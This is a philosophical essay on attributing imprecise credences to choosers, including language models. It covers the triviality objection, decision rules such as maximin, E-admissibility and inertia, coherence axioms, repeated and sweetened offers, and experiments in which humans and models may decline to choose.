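Isaac Levi accepts the result that Elga finds absurd. On Levi's view, a rational agent with imprecise credences need not use the same probability function in two decisions, and refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also think Elga assumes too much and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they defend rules that permit refusing both bets but do not require it.

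This debate is about rationality, and the triviality charge is about attribution, but an interpretationist can't separate the two questions, because interpretationists attribute credences by assuming that the system is rational. If Elga's premise is right, a system that knowingly refuses both bets is irrational, and a representor that permits each refusal separately doesn't make sense of the pair. If Levi is right, the representor does make sense of the pair, but only because the requirements of rationality are so weak. Levi's view therefore protects the explanation best but also leaves it most exposed to the charge of triviality.

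Roberts tries to avoid Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credences as vague. On this view, the agent should maximise expected utility according to her credence function, but it is indeterminate which function in the representor that is. Refusing A is a mistake under some of the functions and correct under others, and the same is true of refusing B. But at least one refusal is a mistake under every function, so it is determinate that an agent who refuses both has made a mistake, but indeterminate which refusal it was.

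The same reasoning applies to our system. It buys at 0.60 and refuses at 0.40, and every credence from 0 to 1 conflicts with at least one of those choices, so making the representor larger can't remove the mistake. The triviality charge doesn't apply to Roberts's account because the account doesn't explain the inconsistency away.

### Planning ahead

Other defenders of imprecise credences reply to Elga with maximin. Someone who followed maximin and considered each bet in isolation would refuse both, because with a band from 0.1 to 0.8 the lowest expected utility is −5 for A and −7.5 for B. But the agent in Elga's case knows that B is coming and can work out what she will do about it. Mahtani sets out the lowest expected utility of each choice about B, including what the agent stands to gain or lose on A:

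| | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

If the agent accepts A, she will accept B too, and if she refuses A, she will refuse B. So in deciding about A she is choosing between a sure 5 and a sure 0, and maximin tells her to accept A. Chandler proves that maximin never leads to two refusals, whatever the band, provided that the agent knows what she believes, remembers what she did, and is certain that her opinion about R won't change and that she will choose rationally next time. Sahlin and Weirich also defend maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes his argument. He adds that it has the drawback of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

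An interpreter can't use this reply to explain a system that has refused both bets, because the reply shows that a maximin agent with foresight wouldn't refuse both. The interpreter needs a permissive rule, and Mahtani argues that planning ahead fails under such a rule. If the agent has accepted A, accepting B brings a sure 5. Refusing B has an expected utility of 12.5 under a credence of 0.1 and −5 under a credence of 0.8, so either choice is permissible. If she has refused A, either choice about B is again permissible. So when she decides about A, her credences, her preferences and the rule aren't enough for her to work out what she will do about B.

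Chandler proves that the permissive rules still allow an agent to refuse both bets. The proof uses a representor with two functions, one that assigns R probability 0 and one that assigns it probability 1, and an agent who thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse B whatever she does about A. Under the function that makes R certain, refusing A has an expected utility of 7.5, the average of 15 and 0, while accepting A has an expected utility of −2.5, the average of 5 and −10, so she may refuse A. She may then refuse B under the other function.

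Mahtani also uses this point against the maximin reply. She holds that people with imprecise credences typically bet unstably at prices inside their band. For someone who has refused A, accepting B is like buying the ticket on R at 0.40, which is well inside a band from 0.1 to 0.8. We should expect that person's choice to be unpredictable, even to them, so they can't plan around it. But Mahtani agrees with Elga that sensible people wouldn't refuse both bets, and thinks the challenge is to explain why people who usually bet unstably inside their band would avoid doing so. She thinks rules about plans or sequences have the right form to explain this, if their defenders can meet Elga's objections. If such a rule is correct, an interpreter has to judge the two refusals together, and no representor permits the pair.

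Precise credences don't automatically solve the problem. Mahtani points out that if someone can have a precise credence and still bet unstably, that person can also refuse both bets. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, observes that a forgone sure gain is a sign of imprecise credences only under assumptions about how precise credences affect behaviour, such as that people who have them maximise expected utility. A system that refuses both bets might equally have one credence that it doesn't always act on.

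### A particular set or some set

So far the charge looks strong against anyone who uses a permissive rule and judges choices one at a time. But its last premise is about hypotheses that would have fitted almost any outcome, and "the system has imprecise credences" can express two different hypotheses. It can mean that a particular representor fits the system, or only that some representor does.

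The ten tickets priced from 0.05 to 0.95 show how much these claims differ in the number of choice patterns they permit. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 requires the system to buy the four tickets priced below 0.4 and refuse the four priced above 0.6. Only the choices at 0.45 and 0.55 are left open, so the band permits 4 of the 1,024 patterns. The claim that some precise credence fits permits 11, because the system must buy every ticket up to some price and refuse all the more expensive ones. The claim that some representor fits permits all 1,024. If the system tossed a fair coin for every ticket, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 would fit its choices about 0.4 per cent of the time, some precise credence would fit about 1.1 per cent of the time, and some representor would fit every time.

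A particular band can therefore be easier to refute than the general claim that the system has a precise credence. The fifth premise gives us no reason to dismiss the band from 0.4 to 0.6, which a single purchase at 0.75 would refute. It does count against the claim that some representor fits, which no pattern of choices about these tickets could refute. To refute that claim we would need something like a purchase at 1.10. (Defenders of precise credences face a version of the same problem if they may add any amount of noise, and so do those who may add as many separate belief states as they like.)

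The set has to rule out some choices that the system might realistically make. Naming a particular set doesn't guarantee this, since the vacuous representor is also a particular set. The interpreter also has to name the set before seeing the choices cited as support for it. Someone who arrives at the band from 0.4 to 0.6 by looking at our system's purchase at 0.60 and refusal at 0.40 can't cite those two choices as support, because some band would have fitted whatever the system had done at those prices. The system's next choices, at other prices, can support the band or refute it.

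An interpreter could also specify the set before seeing any choices, by looking at the evidence the system has. Elga introduces imprecise credences with the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, and he suggests a range from 10 to 80 per cent. For a coin that you know to be fair, your credence in heads should be 0.5. A representor that combines the two would allow a system to buy a ticket on toothpaste at 0.60 and refuse one at 0.40. If the system made the same inconsistent choices about the fair coin, the representor would be wrong.

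Carr's main objection to imprecise credences limits how exact such a claim can be. If unspecific evidence can't single out 0.44 as the right credence, it is hard to see how it could single out a band from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than one from 0.2 to 0.80001. Evidence might justify expecting a wide band for toothpaste and a narrow one for the coin, but the interpreter would still have to infer the ends of each band from the system's choices.

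An interpreter can start by attributing a specific band and end up claiming only that some representor fits. Suppose she attributes a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and the system then buys a bet at 0.75. She can widen the band to 0.75, but that is a new attribution, and the purchase isn't evidence for it because she chose the new limit to accommodate the purchase. If she replies that she was right all along that the system's credence was imprecise, she is now making only the weaker claim, which no choice at a price between 0 and 1 could have disproved.

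## Choices and refusals that limit the set

So far the interpreter has offered two options at a time and recorded one answer to each offer. The interpreter can learn more by adding a third option, making the same offer many times, or offering to buy tickets as well as sell them.

### Options that no credence recommends

Paying 1.10 for the ticket was impermissible because refusing was better in every state. On a menu of three, a representor can forbid an option even if no single alternative is better in every state. Suppose the system must take one of these:

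- 10 dollars if R is true
- 10 dollars if R is false
- 4 dollars whatever happens

This is the earlier choice between two tickets and 45 cents in cash, with larger payoffs. One of the tickets is always worth at least 5, so the sure 4 is never E-admissible. Maximality permits it if the band reaches down to 0.4 and up to 0.6, because the ticket on R is then worth at most 4 at the bottom of the band and the ticket on not-R at most 4 at the top. If the band extends past both values, maximin requires the sure 4.

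Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, use a scaled-down version of this menu. Tossing a fair coin to decide which ticket to take is worth 5 on average, whether or not R is true. A theorem by Pearce generalises the point to any finite number of states and options. If no probability function makes an option best, some lottery over the options on the menu is better than it in every state. Under E-admissibility, the vacuous representor therefore forbids exactly the options that are worse than some such lottery in every state, and no other representor permits more. Maximality compares an option only with others on the menu, so it forbids the sure 4 only if the menu includes the coin toss.

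If the sure amount is raised to 5, all three options are worth 5 at a credence of exactly 0.5, and one of the tickets is worth more at any other credence. The sure 5 is therefore E-admissible if and only if 0.5 is in the representor. A representor that contains only 0.4 and 0.6 permits buying the original ticket at 0.60 and refusing it at 0.40, but rules out the sure 5. The full band from 0.4 to 0.6 permits all three choices.

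An interpreter can build a menu like this for any credence. To test for 0.4, the options would be $10 if R is true, $6.67 if R is false, or a sure $4. All three are worth $4 at a credence of 0.4, and at any other credence one of the tickets is worth more than $4. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove the general result that any two different representors permit different choices from some menu. So attributing a larger set to a system always implies something further about its behaviour, even if offers with two options would never reveal it.

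Their medical example shows how odd the extra permissions can be. One expert gives a 40 per cent chance that a patient has an allergy and a 20 per cent chance that it will be sunny. A second expert says 60 and 80, and both think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. One treatment is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and the other treatment is worth the reverse. A third plan lets the weather decide between the treatments, but reduces the payoff by 0.01. Both experts reject this plan because each gives it an expected utility of 0.55 and gives one of the treatments 0.60. But if we average the experts' probability functions, each treatment has an expected utility of only 0.50, and the weather plan comes out best. Levi requires a representor to include such averages. An interpreter who fills in everything between two members for convenience also permits a system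 to choose a treatment by the weather, even though both experts reject that plan.

### Smaller menus

All three decision rules obey a contraction condition, under which an option that is permissible on one menu stays permissible on any smaller menu that contains it. If the system may take the ticket on R when all three options are available, it may also take it when the only alternative is the sure 4. Under E-admissibility, this holds because a credence that makes the ticket the best of the three options also makes it the better of the two.

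One choice from each menu can't show that a system has broken this condition. Suppose it takes the ticket on R from the menu of three, then takes the sure 4 when only the ticket and the sure 4 are on offer. No precise credence fits both choices, because the first requires a credence of at least 0.5, at which the ticket is worth more than 4. But under a permissive rule, the ticket may have been permissible both times, even though the system took the sure 4 the second time. To find a violation, the interpreter has to know that the ticket was impermissible on the smaller menu.

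A single choice does not show whether the chooser is indifferent between the options or cannot rank them. Letting the chooser name every option it would accept can separate the two. Economists call a rule that assigns each menu a set of acceptable options a choice correspondence. Gerasimou (2021) analysed an experiment on choice correspondences and found that models with incomplete preferences, in which people cannot rank some of the options, best explained the choices of 22 per cent of the subjects. Genuine indifference accounted for up to 19 per cent of all possible comparisons on average.

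### The axioms for coherent choice

Call an option rejected if it is impermissible on a given menu, and say that menu B loses to menu A if every option in B is rejected when we combine the two. Seidenfeld and colleagues then give these axioms:

- Axiom 1a: a rejected option stays rejected when the menu grows. (This is the contraction condition put the other way round.)
- Axiom 1b: a rejected option stays rejected when other rejected options leave the menu.
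- Axiom 2a, independence: B loses to A if and only if it still does after we mix every option in both menus with the same further option, in the same proportions.
- Axiom 2b, mixtures: an option that is rejected when the menu includes all lotteries over its options is also rejected without those lotteries.
- Axioms 3a and 3b, continuity: suppose a sequence of menus Bₙ approaches B, a sequence Aₙ approaches A, and each Bₙ loses to Aₙ. Then B loses to every menu that A loses to, and every menu that loses to B also loses to A.
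- Axioms 4a and 4b, dominance: suppose one option pays at least as much as another in every state. If the better one is on the menu, removing the worse one never makes a rejected third option permissible. Nor does replacing the worse one with the better one.

A system that follows E-admissibility with any representor satisfies all the axioms, so a clear violation of even one axiom rules out every representor under E-admissibility, including the vacuous one. Conversely, a system that satisfies all the axioms chooses as if it had a set of probability functions paired with utility functions, although these utilities may vary slightly from one state to another.

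Maximality breaks Axiom 2b, since it can permit the sure 4 until someone adds the coin toss. Maximin breaks Axiom 2a. With a band from 0.25 to 0.75, the ticket on R is worth as little as 2.50, so maximin selects the sure 4. Suppose the system instead gets what it chose only if a fair coin lands heads, and gets the ticket on not-R if the coin lands tails. Choosing the ticket on R is now worth 5 whether or not R is true, while choosing the sure 4 is worth as little as 3.25, so maximin selects the ticket. The coin and the prize for tails are the same whichever option the system chooses, so by independence they shouldn't change the choice.

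### Reading repetition as unanimity

All these tests depend on knowing what a system rejects. A single purchase at 0.30 doesn't show that the system rejects refusing at that price, but a hundred purchases without a refusal might. On what we can call the unanimity reading, every member of a system's representor recommends any choice the system repeats without ever reversing. A system that always buys at some price then has no member below that price, and one that always refuses has no member above it. If a system sometimes buys and sometimes refuses, its representor must have a member on each side of the price, or one exactly at it.

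The choices then limit how wide the set can be, as well as how narrow. Suppose a system always buys at 0.30, always refuses at 0.70, and does some of each at 0.40 and 0.60. Its set must span at least 0.40 to 0.60 and can't extend beyond 0.30 to 0.70, which rules out the vacuous representor. If the system instead always refuses at 0.20 and always buys at 0.30, every member must be at most 0.20 and at least 0.30. No number meets both conditions, so no representor fits, however many members it has.

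The triviality charge relied on the idea that adding members to a representor never stops it from fitting the choices. That was true because the representor only had to permit each choice. Once some choices require all the members to agree, a set can be too big to fit them.

The ten tickets priced from 0.05 to 0.95 show how much this changes. If we offer each ticket many times, the system may always buy it, always refuse it, or do some of each, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible patterns. A representor fits a pattern only if, as the price rises, the system always buys, then varies, then always refuses. Any of these three stages may be missing. Only 66 patterns meet this condition, about 0.1 per cent of the total, whereas with single choices every pattern fitted some representor. A precise credence fits 21 of the 66, including those where the credence equals one of the prices and the system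 varies at that price because of the tie.

The unanimity reading assumes that a system will sooner or later take every option its rule permits, which a permissive rule doesn't guarantee. Mahtani's agent, for example, has an arbitrary policy of accepting, so it always buys at 0.50. The unanimity reading would wrongly treat these purchases as proof that the agent's set has no member below 0.50. An interpretationist may not mind this error if nothing else in the agent's behaviour reveals the wider band. But its choices from other menus might reveal it, and then the two kinds of evidence would conflict.

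### How many repetitions are enough

Suppose both options are permissible at some price and the system refuses with probability r each time, independently. The chance of n purchases in a row is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 0.5, five purchases in a row have about a 3 per cent chance. The chance falls below 5 per cent after 14 purchases if r is 0.2, 29 if r is 0.1 and 299 if r is 0.01. No number of purchases is enough to rule out that both options are permissible unless the interpreter first sets a minimum for how often a system would take a permissible option.

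Testing many prices further increases the number of repetitions needed. If a system is equally likely to buy or refuse at each of ten prices, and we make each offer five times, there is a 48 per cent chance that all five answers will match for at least one price. With ten repetitions, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

The repetitions also have to be independent. If the interpreter makes every offer in the same conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers and may stick to them. If the interpreter starts a new conversation each time but sets the model to give its most probable answer, a thousand runs of one prompt will normally produce the same answer and be no more informative than a single run. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the answers are. A model that answers "buy" rather than "refuse" 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 will answer "buy"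 about 98 per cent of the time at 0.1, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power. Counting repetitions at a low temperature would therefore show near-unanimity that comes mostly from the setting.

Repeating a question is more informative if the wording or the order of the options changes each time. I'd trust agreement across twenty wordings much more than agreement across a thousand identical runs. But if the system reverses its choice, it may be reacting to the wording.

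### Refusing to buy and refusing to sell

A system that refuses to buy the ticket at 0.50 may think R is unlikely. To check, the interpreter can ask it to sell the same ticket, which means receiving 0.50 now and paying 1 dollar if R is true. If the system's credence in R is x, selling is worth 0.50 − x. A system with a precise credence should sell if that credence is below 0.50 and buy if it is above, so the only precise credence that permits refusing both is 0.50. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 permits both refusals at every price in the band.

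Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, defends people who refuse in this way. The standard argument that credences must obey the rules of probability assumes that, for any bet at any price, you will take one side or the other. Bradley thinks this is unreasonable when you know too little about the chances. If you would pay nothing for a bet on yellow because you have no idea how many marbles are yellow, it doesn't follow that you are confident the marble won't be yellow. Forcing you to take a side would produce numbers that needn't reflect your beliefs. For example, if you had to bet at prices of only 0 or 1, your choices would make you look certain of everything.

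Imprecise credences still don't permit every refusal. Bradley describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone might refuse a ticket that pays 1 dollar if yellow is drawn, and another that pays 1 dollar if blue is drawn, when each costs 0.10. But adding a 1-dollar ticket on red at 0.30 makes a package that costs 0.50 and pays 1 dollar whichever marble is drawn, so refusing the package is impermissible on every representor.

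Bradley proves that even without the assumption about taking sides, the highest prices a reasonable agent will pay must behave like the lowest values in a band. For example, an agent who would pay up to 0.20 for a ticket on yellow and up to 0.30 for one on blue must be willing to pay at least 0.50 for a ticket on "yellow or blue". The agent's highest buying price for a ticket also can't exceed its lowest selling price. An interpreter can test these conditions even on a system that turns down most of what it is offered.

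### Small sweeteners

An agent that refuses both sides of a bet at 0.50 could still be indifferent between its options. A small improvement to one option, called a sweetener, would lead an indifferent agent to choose that option but might leave an undecided agent undecided. The earlier price cut to 0.49 is an example.

Interpreters can also measure a band with sweeteners, which are small bonuses added to an option. Suppose the system refuses to buy at 0.50, and interpreters add a bonus for buying. If its band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value of buying without the bonus could be as low as −10 cents, so the system may keep refusing until the bonus passes 10 cents. A refusal with a 15-cent bonus would rule out this band. Interpreters can find the top of the band in the same way, by adding a bonus for selling.

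A system with a precise credence of 0.5 would give the same answers if it treated every bet as carrying a hidden cost of 10 cents. Bets on a fair coin can serve as a control. If the system also turns down a 9-cent bonus for betting on the coin, it probably dislikes betting, since nobody should have a wide range of credences for a coin they know to be fair.

Which refusals are permitted also depends on whether the offers come together or separately. Suppose one menu lets the system buy at 0.45, sell at 0.55, or do neither. Buying is worth x − 0.45 and selling is worth 0.55 − x, and at every credence at least one of these is positive. "Neither" is never E-admissible, for the same reason that the sure 4 never was, but maximality permits it if the band reaches from 0.45 to 0.55. With that band, both rules permit the system to refuse both the purchase and the sale if the interpreter offers them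 separately.

### Why a default rule is needed

Permissive rules allow refusals inside the band but don't predict them. The economist Truman Bewley suggested a rule that does, called inertia, under which an agent keeps what it has unless some alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in its set. Under this rule, a system with a band from 0.4 to 0.6 buys only at prices below 0.4, sells only at prices above 0.6, and always refuses in between.

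Maximin predicts the same refusals as inertia when the system starts with no ticket. To tell them apart, we could give the system a ticket and then offer to buy the ticket for 0.50 in cash. Under maximin the ticket is worth 0.40, its lowest expected value, so the system takes the cash. Under inertia the system keeps the ticket it now has, because the cash isn't better under every member of the set.

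Inertia fits naturally with imprecise credences, but it can't explain our original example of a system that buys at 0.60 and refuses at 0.40. Under inertia, buying at 0.60 requires every credence in the set to be above 0.60, while refusing at 0.40 requires at least one to be 0.40 or lower. No set meets both conditions. An interpreter who adopts inertia to predict steady refusals therefore can't also explain these choices, at least if the same rule governs buying and refusing.

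Inertia also changes what repeated refusals show. Suppose a system always refuses to buy at 0.45 and always refuses to sell at 0.55. On the unanimity reading, the refusals to buy confine the band to 0.45 and below, and the refusals to sell confine it to 0.55 and above, so no representor fits. Under inertia, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 predicts this behaviour. The unanimity reading is therefore safe for purchases and sales, but it is safe for refusals only if the system doesn't refuse by default. The interpreter has to decide on the default rule before looking at the refusals, because a rule chosen afterwards is one more way to make any pattern fit.

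### What people do when they can decline to choose

Economists have run several experiments in which people could decline to rank two options. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked students in Maastricht to choose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with a prize of 15 euros for drawing their colour. The mix in one urn was unknown throughout, while the other urn's known mix went from 100 red balls to none in steps of five over 21 decisions. Participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

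Anyone with a single credence about the unknown urn should be indifferent at most once. Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48 per cent chose the middle option at least twice, and only 23 per cent never chose it. Most of those who chose it at least twice did so in consecutive decisions, as we would expect if they had a range of credences.

The most useful part of the design is a second experiment, which replaced the unknown urn with a sure 7.50 euros. If people had been choosing the middle option out of carelessness, or because they didn't care about small differences, they should have kept choosing it, but 90 per cent now chose it at most once. In a third experiment, Cettolin and Riedl raised the prize for the unknown urn to 20 euros. A band from 0.33 to 0.47 would then put the undecided range at known chances of about 0.44 to 0.63. The middle answers did move towards higher chances,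 but the increase was statistically significant only at 0.55 and 0.60. A band also predicts more middle answers overall, and there was no significant increase in these.

Some people may choose the coin toss because they want to randomise. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, the published version, added an experiment to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. Among participants whose choices conflicted with the standard models, about half fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a preference for randomising, and the rest fitted both. These participants were about half of the sample, so the clear cases of incomplete preferences were roughly a quarter of everyone. *Ranges of Randomization* also reports that preferences for randomising are widespread. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed a mechanism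 to identify the choices that broad classes of complete preferences could produce, so that any other choice shows an inability to rank the options. They still found such choices, along with others that reflected indifference or hedging.

The consequences of choosing the middle option vary between experiments. According to *Why Do People Prefer Randomisation?* (2019), in some of them it has no direct financial consequences. It is easy to say "I am not sure" when nothing follows from it, and an AI system's answer of "neither" has the same weakness unless the prompt specifies what happens next.

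In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) gave people choices among real goods. One group had to choose every time, while the other could defer at a small cost. They tested consistency using the weak axiom of revealed preference, which someone violates by choosing X when Y is available and then choosing Y when X is available. Before exclusions, 56 per cent of the people who had to choose (73 of 130) never violated it, compared with 72 per cent of those who could defer (155 of 215), according to the paper's supplement.

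People who defer make fewer choices that could conflict, so this comparison may make them look more consistent than they are. Still, Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that a model of incomplete preferences accounted better for the second group's choices and deferrals taken together. Some of the inconsistency interpreters find in AI systems quite possibly comes from never letting the systems decline to choose.

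### Language models offered "equal" and "depends"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, did let language models decline to choose, though between values, not bets. They asked 24 models which value should take priority in each pair drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They also gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas in which such values conflict. In one version the models had to pick a side, and in another they could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends.

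On the abstract questions, models gave one of the two neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral-3-8B almost never picked a side, but LLaMA 3.1 and LLaMA 4 still usually did.

Allowing neutral answers also changed how well a model's stated values matched its choices in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values once by a model's answers to the abstract questions and once by its choices in the dilemmas, leaving out neutral answers. When LLaMA-3.1-405B could be neutral on the abstract questions but had to pick a side in the dilemmas, the correlation between its two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, which resembles the result for people who could defer. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained to support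 a ranking.

I don't think these results show that the models have imprecise credences, or even incomplete preferences. "It depends" is a sensible answer to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, even for someone with firm views about every particular case. That answer is harder to explain away in a detailed dilemma, but it also covered "cannot decide", and the experiment had no sweetener (a small benefit added to one side). An interpreter could add one to a dilemma that a model calls equal and see whether the model then picks that side.

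The models always gave their most probable answer, so repeating identical runs would have added no information. The large differences between model families could reflect how developers trained the models to answer contested questions.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with credence

The model trained not to gamble would refuse to sell as well as to buy, so an interpreter who assumes inertia would give it the vacuous representor, which would reflect its training rather than its credences. A scoring program may also record a refusal when a model runs out of space before it finishes explaining and answers, or when it replies in words the program doesn't recognise. Mahajan and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers into categories, so any answer it misread as neutral would have inflated the neutral share. A model may also favour the last option on a list, whatever that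 option is.

The interpreter has to remove these refusals before fitting a band, because each one looks like extra width. Offers with an obvious right answer will expose many of them. If a system turns down a free ticket, or a ticket that costs $0.50 and pays $1 whether or not R is true, its credence in R isn't the reason. If it refuses bets on a fair coin at generous prices, it has some general objection to betting. Rewording the same decision, for example as whether to treat a patient, can show whether the word "bet" is the problem. Shuffling the options exposes a preference for a position on the list.

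The interpreter should choose these checks in advance and apply them to every system. Excluding refusals because they don't fit the band would bring back the triviality problem. Cettolin and Riedl set a good example. In their first experiment, they excluded 20 of the 55 participants for choosing the worse option in the first or last decision, where one urn was plainly no better than the other. They also reported that the results for all 55 were qualitatively the same.

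### Which sets survive

In the table, L is the lowest credence in R that the representor contains and H is the highest. "No set" means that even the vacuous representor fails. Patterns with "always" or "never" ignore exact ties and use the unanimity reading, except that refusals under inertia only need to follow from the rule. If a menu has no default, inertia adds nothing to maximality.

| Pattern | E-admissibility | Maximality | Maximality with inertia | Maximin |
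|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1.10 for the ticket on R | No set | No set | No set | No set |
| Takes a sure 4 over 10 if R and 10 if not-R | No set | L ≤ 0.4, H ≥ 0.6 | L ≤ 0.4, H ≥ 0.6 | L ≤ 0.4, H ≥ 0.6 |
| Takes a sure 5 over the same two tickets | Set contains 0.5 | L ≤ 0.5, H ≥ 0.5 | L ≤ 0.5, H ≥ 0.5 | L ≤ 0.5, H ≥ 0.5 |
| Sometimes takes 10 if R when 10 if not-R and a sure 4 are also on offer, but never when the sure 4 is the only alternative | No set | No set | No set | No set |
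| Buys once at 0.60 and refuses once at 0.40 | L ≤ 0.40, H ≥ 0.60 | L ≤ 0.40, H ≥ 0.60 | No set | No set |
| Always buys at 0.30 and always refuses at 0.70 | L ≥ 0.30, H ≤ 0.70 | L ≥ 0.30, H ≤ 0.70 | L from 0.30 to 0.70 | L from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Always refuses at 0.20 and always buys at 0.30 | No set | No set | No set | No set |
| Refuses once to buy at 0.45 and once, separately, to sell at 0.55 | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 |
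| Always refuses both of those separate offers | No set | No set | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 |
| Answers "neither" when one menu offers both | No set | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 | L ≤ 0.45, H ≥ 0.55 |

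## Choosing the smallest adequate set

An interpreter who can always widen the set of credences attributed to a system needs a rule for when to stop. One natural rule is to attribute no more imprecision than the choices require. If a system buys the ticket on R at 0.60 and refuses it at 0.40, the interpreter would attribute a band from 0.4 to 0.6 rather than one from 0.2 to 0.9. The narrower band rules out a purchase at 0.75, which the wider one would permit. But "smallest" can mean several things, some of which hardly restrict the interpreter.

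### What "smallest" means

Suppose an adequate set counts as smallest if the interpreter can't remove any member without making it inadequate. The set {0.4, 0.6} passes this test, because without 0.6 it wouldn't permit the purchase and without 0.4 it wouldn't permit the refusal. But {0.3, 0.7} passes for the same reason. {0, 1} also passes, and it permits the system to buy or refuse at any price from 0 to 1, so this test doesn't rule out the most permissive sets.

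Counting members doesn't single out a smallest adequate set either. No single credence permits both choices, so the minimum is two, but any pair with one credence of at most 0.40 and one of at least 0.60 is adequate. The count is also a poor guide to how much a set permits. {0, 1} has only two members, but it permits far more purchases and refusals than the full band from 0.4 to 0.6, which has infinitely many.

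The width of the band does give a definite answer. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2017) measures the precision of a credence as 1 minus the distance between the ends of its band, so a band from 0.4 to 0.6 has a precision of 0.8. Any adequate band for our two choices must reach down to 0.4 and up to 0.6, so this band is the narrowest. For tickets on one proposition, the narrowest band runs from the lowest price the system refused to the highest price it paid, unless the lowest refusal is above the highest purchase. In that case, a single credence between the two prices fits every choice, and the width is zero.

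This determines the ends of the band but not which credences between them belong to the set, since {0.4, 0.6} is as wide as the full band from 0.4 to 0.6. Choices from the menu with a sure 5 can distinguish the two. If the interpreter didn't want to rely on ties, there would be no narrowest band, because any band that worked could be made slightly narrower and still work.

Choosing the narrowest band doesn't by itself answer the triviality charge. Every pattern of purchases and refusals at prices between 0 and 1 has a narrowest adequate band, so no such pattern could show that the system has no adequate band. The interpreter does gain a particular band, which later choices can refute, and a measure of how inconsistent the earlier choices were. For our system the width is 0.20, the same as the lowest total cost in the best-fit approach. Calling that number "imprecision" doesn't show that an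 imprecise credence produced the choices.

In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) explicitly use a similar number to measure inconsistency. They study people who divide a budget between assets that pay out in different states of the world. In one version of their method, a person may have a different belief for each choice, and the researchers look for the smallest spread of beliefs under which every choice maximises expected utility. The spread is at most e if the odds of one state against another never differ by more than a factor of 1 + e between choices. For example, credences of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to odds of 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, which differ by a factor of 2.25, so e is 1.25. A large enough e fits any data, and Echenique and colleagues present the smallest e that fits as a distance from expected utility theory.

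### Several propositions at once

The probability functions that fit a given choice form a region. An adequate set must contain at least one function from each choice's region. With several propositions, there can be more than one smallest adequate set.

Let S be the proposition that it will rain in London tomorrow, and suppose the system buys tickets on R and on S at 0.60 and refuses both at 0.40. Two functions are enough to account for these choices, but more than one pair will do. One function could give both propositions 0.6 while the other gives both 0.4, or one could give R 0.6 and S 0.4 while the other does the reverse. With either pair, the bands for R and S run from 0.4 to 0.6, but the pairs differ on whether the system may buy a bundle of one ticket on each for 1.10. With the first pair, the bundle is worth 1.20 under one function, so the system may buy it. With the second, it is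 worth exactly 1 under both functions, so the system must refuse.

The answer can also depend on how the interpreter measures width. Suppose the system refuses the ticket on R at 0.50, refuses the ticket on S at 0.50, and buys the bundle at 1.20. The refusals need a function that gives R at most 0.50 and one that gives S at most 0.50, while the purchase needs a function on which the two credences add up to at least 1.20. Here are three ways to meet these conditions:

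| Band for R | Band for S | Widest band | Total width | Propositions with an imprecise credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 only | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

An interpreter who wants to keep the widest band as narrow as possible should attribute imprecise credences in both propositions. One who wants as few imprecise credences as possible should attribute only one, but has no reason to choose R over S. All three attributions have the same total width.

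Comparing the odds at the ends of a band can also rank widths differently from subtracting the ends. By subtraction, a band from 0.01 to 0.05 is a fifth as wide as one from 0.4 to 0.6. But the odds at its ends differ by a factor of about 5.2, compared with 2.25 for the other band, so it is wider on the measure that Echenique and colleagues use.

A defender of the policy can choose the measure in advance and, where several sets tie, attribute only what they have in common. In the example with four separate offers, that would be a band from 0.4 to 0.6 for each proposition, with no claim about how the two credences are related. The offer of a bundle at 1.10 could then help settle that question.

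### A stray purchase at 0.95

Suppose our system, after buying at 0.60 and refusing at 0.40, buys the ticket once at 0.95. The narrowest adequate band now runs from 0.4 to 0.95. This band permits 64 patterns of choices for the ten tickets priced from 0.05 to 0.95, up from 4 under the band from 0.4 to 0.6. It also permits purchases at 0.70 and 0.80, even if the system has refused at those prices a hundred times.

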